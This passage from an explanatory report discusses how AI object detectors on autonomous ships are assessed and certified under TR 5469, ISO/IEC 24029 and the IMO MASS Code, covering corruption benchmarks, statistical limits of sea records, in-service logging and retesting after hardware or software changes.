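Usage level A1 covers AI within a safety-related system that can make decisions automatically. A detector that steers a crewless ship would fall under this level. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function and affects it only indirectly. A detector on a bridge with a full human look-out might qualify, but only while the crew keeps looking. If they start to rely on the screen, a missed vessel becomes critical and level C no longer applies.

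TR 5469 sorts technology into Classes I to III. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, developers have to supplement them with other methods, such as extra verification. For Class III, no known method reduced the risk sufficiently when TR 5469 was written. Deep-learning models are more likely to fall in Class II or III. Robustness evidence therefore matters a great deal for a ship's detector, because its developers have to show that suitable extra methods exist before they can argue for Class II.

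Wang and colleagues write that AMLAS, IEC 61508 and TR 5469 "explicitly require" a verification phase before deployment. This overstates the status of TR 5469, which is a technical report that offers guidance rather than mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko explains in *ISO/IEC TR 5469*.

The British standards catalogue still listed TR 5469 as current in August 2026, so it had apparently not been replaced. TS 22440, a specification with actual requirements, is in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* entry listed it as a working draft in May 2024, and ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* adds a second part with guidance.

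The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second part explains how to use formal methods. Certified bounds count as formal evidence, and sea trials count as empirical evidence. The series helps a developer choose and describe a method, but the developer still has to decide how many missed boats are acceptable.

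### The rules in late 2026

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026 (dates from DNV's *IMO MSC 111*). The code has applied on a non-mandatory basis since 1 July, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO plans to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030.

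IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the adopted text of the code. The code applies to cargo ships, so it does not cover crewless passenger ferries, warships or naval auxiliaries. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to vessels under 500 gross tonnage, which would include many of the small craft researchers use for trials.

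Under the code's navigation chapter, the navigation system should maintain "adequate situational awareness", but the chapter adds no look-out rule to COLREG. Continuous monitoring depends on the ship's operational envelope, the code's term for the ship's stated capabilities and limits. The envelope can include visibility, sea state, daylight and the number of ships nearby. Remote operators may keep the watch from shore, but one human master must always be responsible for the ship.

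The code is more specific about failing sensors. Each autonomous system has its own operating limits and should be able to detect whether it is within them. If the camera exceeds its limits but the ship as a whole can continue safely, the ship is in a degraded state. If the ship leaves its own operating envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and tested. In the example, slowing to 4 knots when visibility is 3 nautical miles would be a response to a degraded state, and stopping when it is 2 nautical miles would be a fallback. The system should also raise an alert when a critical component is about to exceed its limits, to give the operator more time to respond.

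Under the code, designers should also consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Heavy rain is an obvious example because it can impair both the camera and the radar. Multiplying the two sensors' separate miss rates would not satisfy this provision.

A flag state can let a recognised organisation, often a classification society, issue the certificates. Classification societies also have their own rules. DNV, for example, offers AROS class notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships.

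Most of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, including its accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems, does not apply directly to equipment covered by the Marine Equipment Directive. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes technical specifications under the directive. A manufacturer would therefore meet them later, as part of marine equipment rules.

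The MASS Code's chapters on navigation, design and approval give no maximum miss rate, and neither do AMLAS or TR 5469. IEC 61508 gives figures for a complete safety function, which someone has to convert into misses per encounter. The MASS Code sets a general standard, the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and leaves the applicant and the flag state to agree on the evaluation criteria for each ship. Two flag states could therefore accept different miss rates for the same detector.

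### How much a benchmark can support

Wang and colleagues argue that corruption benchmarks can form part of verification because they are controlled, repeatable and easy to extend. They call their results "directly actionable for industrial practice" and suggest that operators respond to weak spots with further training or human oversight.

The main objection is that a severity level has no known relation to accident risk. YOLOv8x keeps 85.4% of its clean score on SeaShips, averaged over 25 corruptions, but that figure can't be compared with the 0.5% limit. For that, a tester would need to count misses per encounter for small craft only, at 2 nautical miles and at the ship's own threshold, and weight them by the weather on the route. The average also includes conditions in which the detector does far worse, so a flag state that accepted 85.4% as a pass mark could approve a ship whose detector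 finds almost nothing when the lens is wet.

One reply is that approval happens in stages, and early stages can use weaker evidence. The MASS Code allows provisional certificates for ships still under test, once each of their systems has passed its own tests. These certificates limit the ship to a stated area and period. The code also calls for extra protection during the trials, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. Under the code, simulation can be part of the testing but "should not replace full-scale testing".

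Under this scheme, a benchmark could help decide whether a detector is good enough to go to sea with a crew on look-out. The crew would protect the ship and record the boats that both sensors miss, which the ship cannot record by itself. After 18 months, the example ship would have its 600 encounters. Hiring a boat to make repeated approaches would not speed this up much, because views of one hull are not independent encounters.

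Another reply is to restrict the operating conditions. A ship that never relies on its camera in fog needs no evidence that the camera works in fog, but it does need evidence that it recognises fog early enough. If a fog bank lies a mile ahead, a visibility meter on the mast still measures clear air, while boats inside the bank are already hidden. The run-time check against AIS and radar contacts described earlier could help, and could also cover charted buoys.

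These arguments justify using a benchmark to reject detectors, compare them and plan trials, but they don't justify treating its score as a miss rate. A safety case that relies only on synthetic corruptions, however many, doesn't establish how errors on images relate to missed vessels in encounters at sea.

### The record at sea

Years of service without a collision, which an operator might cite, are weaker evidence than they seem. In the example, a ship that missed 5% of all small craft, 50 times the permitted rate, would fail to notice 100 boats a year. But only two encounters a year depend on the ship alone to avoid a collision, so it would still average only one collision in ten years.

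If ten ships sail for a year without a collision, the 95% upper limit on the collision rate is about 0.3 per ship per year, 150 times the target of 0.002. Supporting the target from accident statistics would take about 1,500 ship-years without a collision. For the same reason, a lack of published accident reports blaming a camera would not show that cameras rarely miss boats. Radar or the other crew may also have prevented a collision after a missed detection, and an investigator can identify a missed detection only if the ship stored the images and the detector's boxes.

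A sea trial can at least show that a missed detection can lead to a collision. The Plymouth poisoning test ended in a collision, but because the fault was planted, the test can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary detector would cause one.

More useful in-service evidence comes from late detections. A boat the camera misses at 2 nautical miles will often appear at 1, and the ship can log the distance at which it first detects each vessel. If the share of small craft first detected beyond 2 nautical miles falls from nine in ten to seven in ten, the operator can check for a dirty window or a focus fault before the ship misses any boat completely. The log omits boats the ship never detected, so occasional voyages with a human look-out are still necessary.

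Under the MASS Code, ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Thirty days may be long enough for investigating an accident, but it is too short for spotting a slow decline in detection performance. The operator could keep a short record of every encounter for years and delete most of the video.

IMO plans to collect data on the voluntary code before it finishes the binding one, and its road map includes an agreed template for the data. If the template had fields for first-detection distances and for vessels that only one sensor found, regulators would gain the basis they now lack for setting a numerical limit.

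### Retesting after a change

Evidence about a detector applies to a particular combination of lens, sensor, image processing, network and threshold. Changing any of these can invalidate some of the evidence. The MASS Code calls for a review of the ship's concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship works and within what limits, whenever hardware or software changes. If the original assumptions no longer hold, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. Major modifications, which may include updates that affect the stability of a software system, also require an additional survey.

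The code does not say whether a new noise filter in the camera's own software counts as major. Manufacturers may treat it as routine maintenance, but stronger noise removal can erase a boat a few pixels across. For a detector, the owner and the flag state should agree beforehand which changes trigger which tests. A reasonable list might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that may still be usable | What to test again |
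|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Stored recordings, trial plans | All detection tests, compared boat by boat |
| New lens or sensor | Weather and traffic data | Detection range, noise, glare and pitch, with new recordings |
| New noise removal, compression or enhancement | Raw recordings | The smallest and faintest boats first |
| New detection threshold | Stored boxes, including low-scoring ones | Misses and false alarms, then the tracker |
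| New route | Miss rates for each condition | The weighting by weather, and any new types of boat |

The boat-by-boat comparison matters because overall recall shows only the net change. A retrained network could find ten more vessels in total but miss a dozen open boats near the horizon that the old one found, which would weaken the safety case for the small-craft hazard.

Stored recordings make some of these tests much cheaper, but to test a new compression setting, the ship must have saved the images before they were compressed. Testing a new lens always requires new recordings. Mounting the old and new cameras side by side for a few weeks exposes both to the same boats and weather, so any difference in missed vessels comes from the equipment.

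A detector that keeps learning at sea would change after every voyage and need new tests each time. TR 5469 warns that continuous learning undermines verification because the system gradually moves away from the version that passed. For AI that can affect a safety function, the example scheme in TR 5469 allows learning only during development. Ships can still collect difficult images in service, but developers should train on them ashore and release the result as a new version with its own tests.

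Attack test results also go out of date even when nothing on board has changed. Walter and colleagues recommend repeating the tests periodically because new attack methods appear after a ship is certified.
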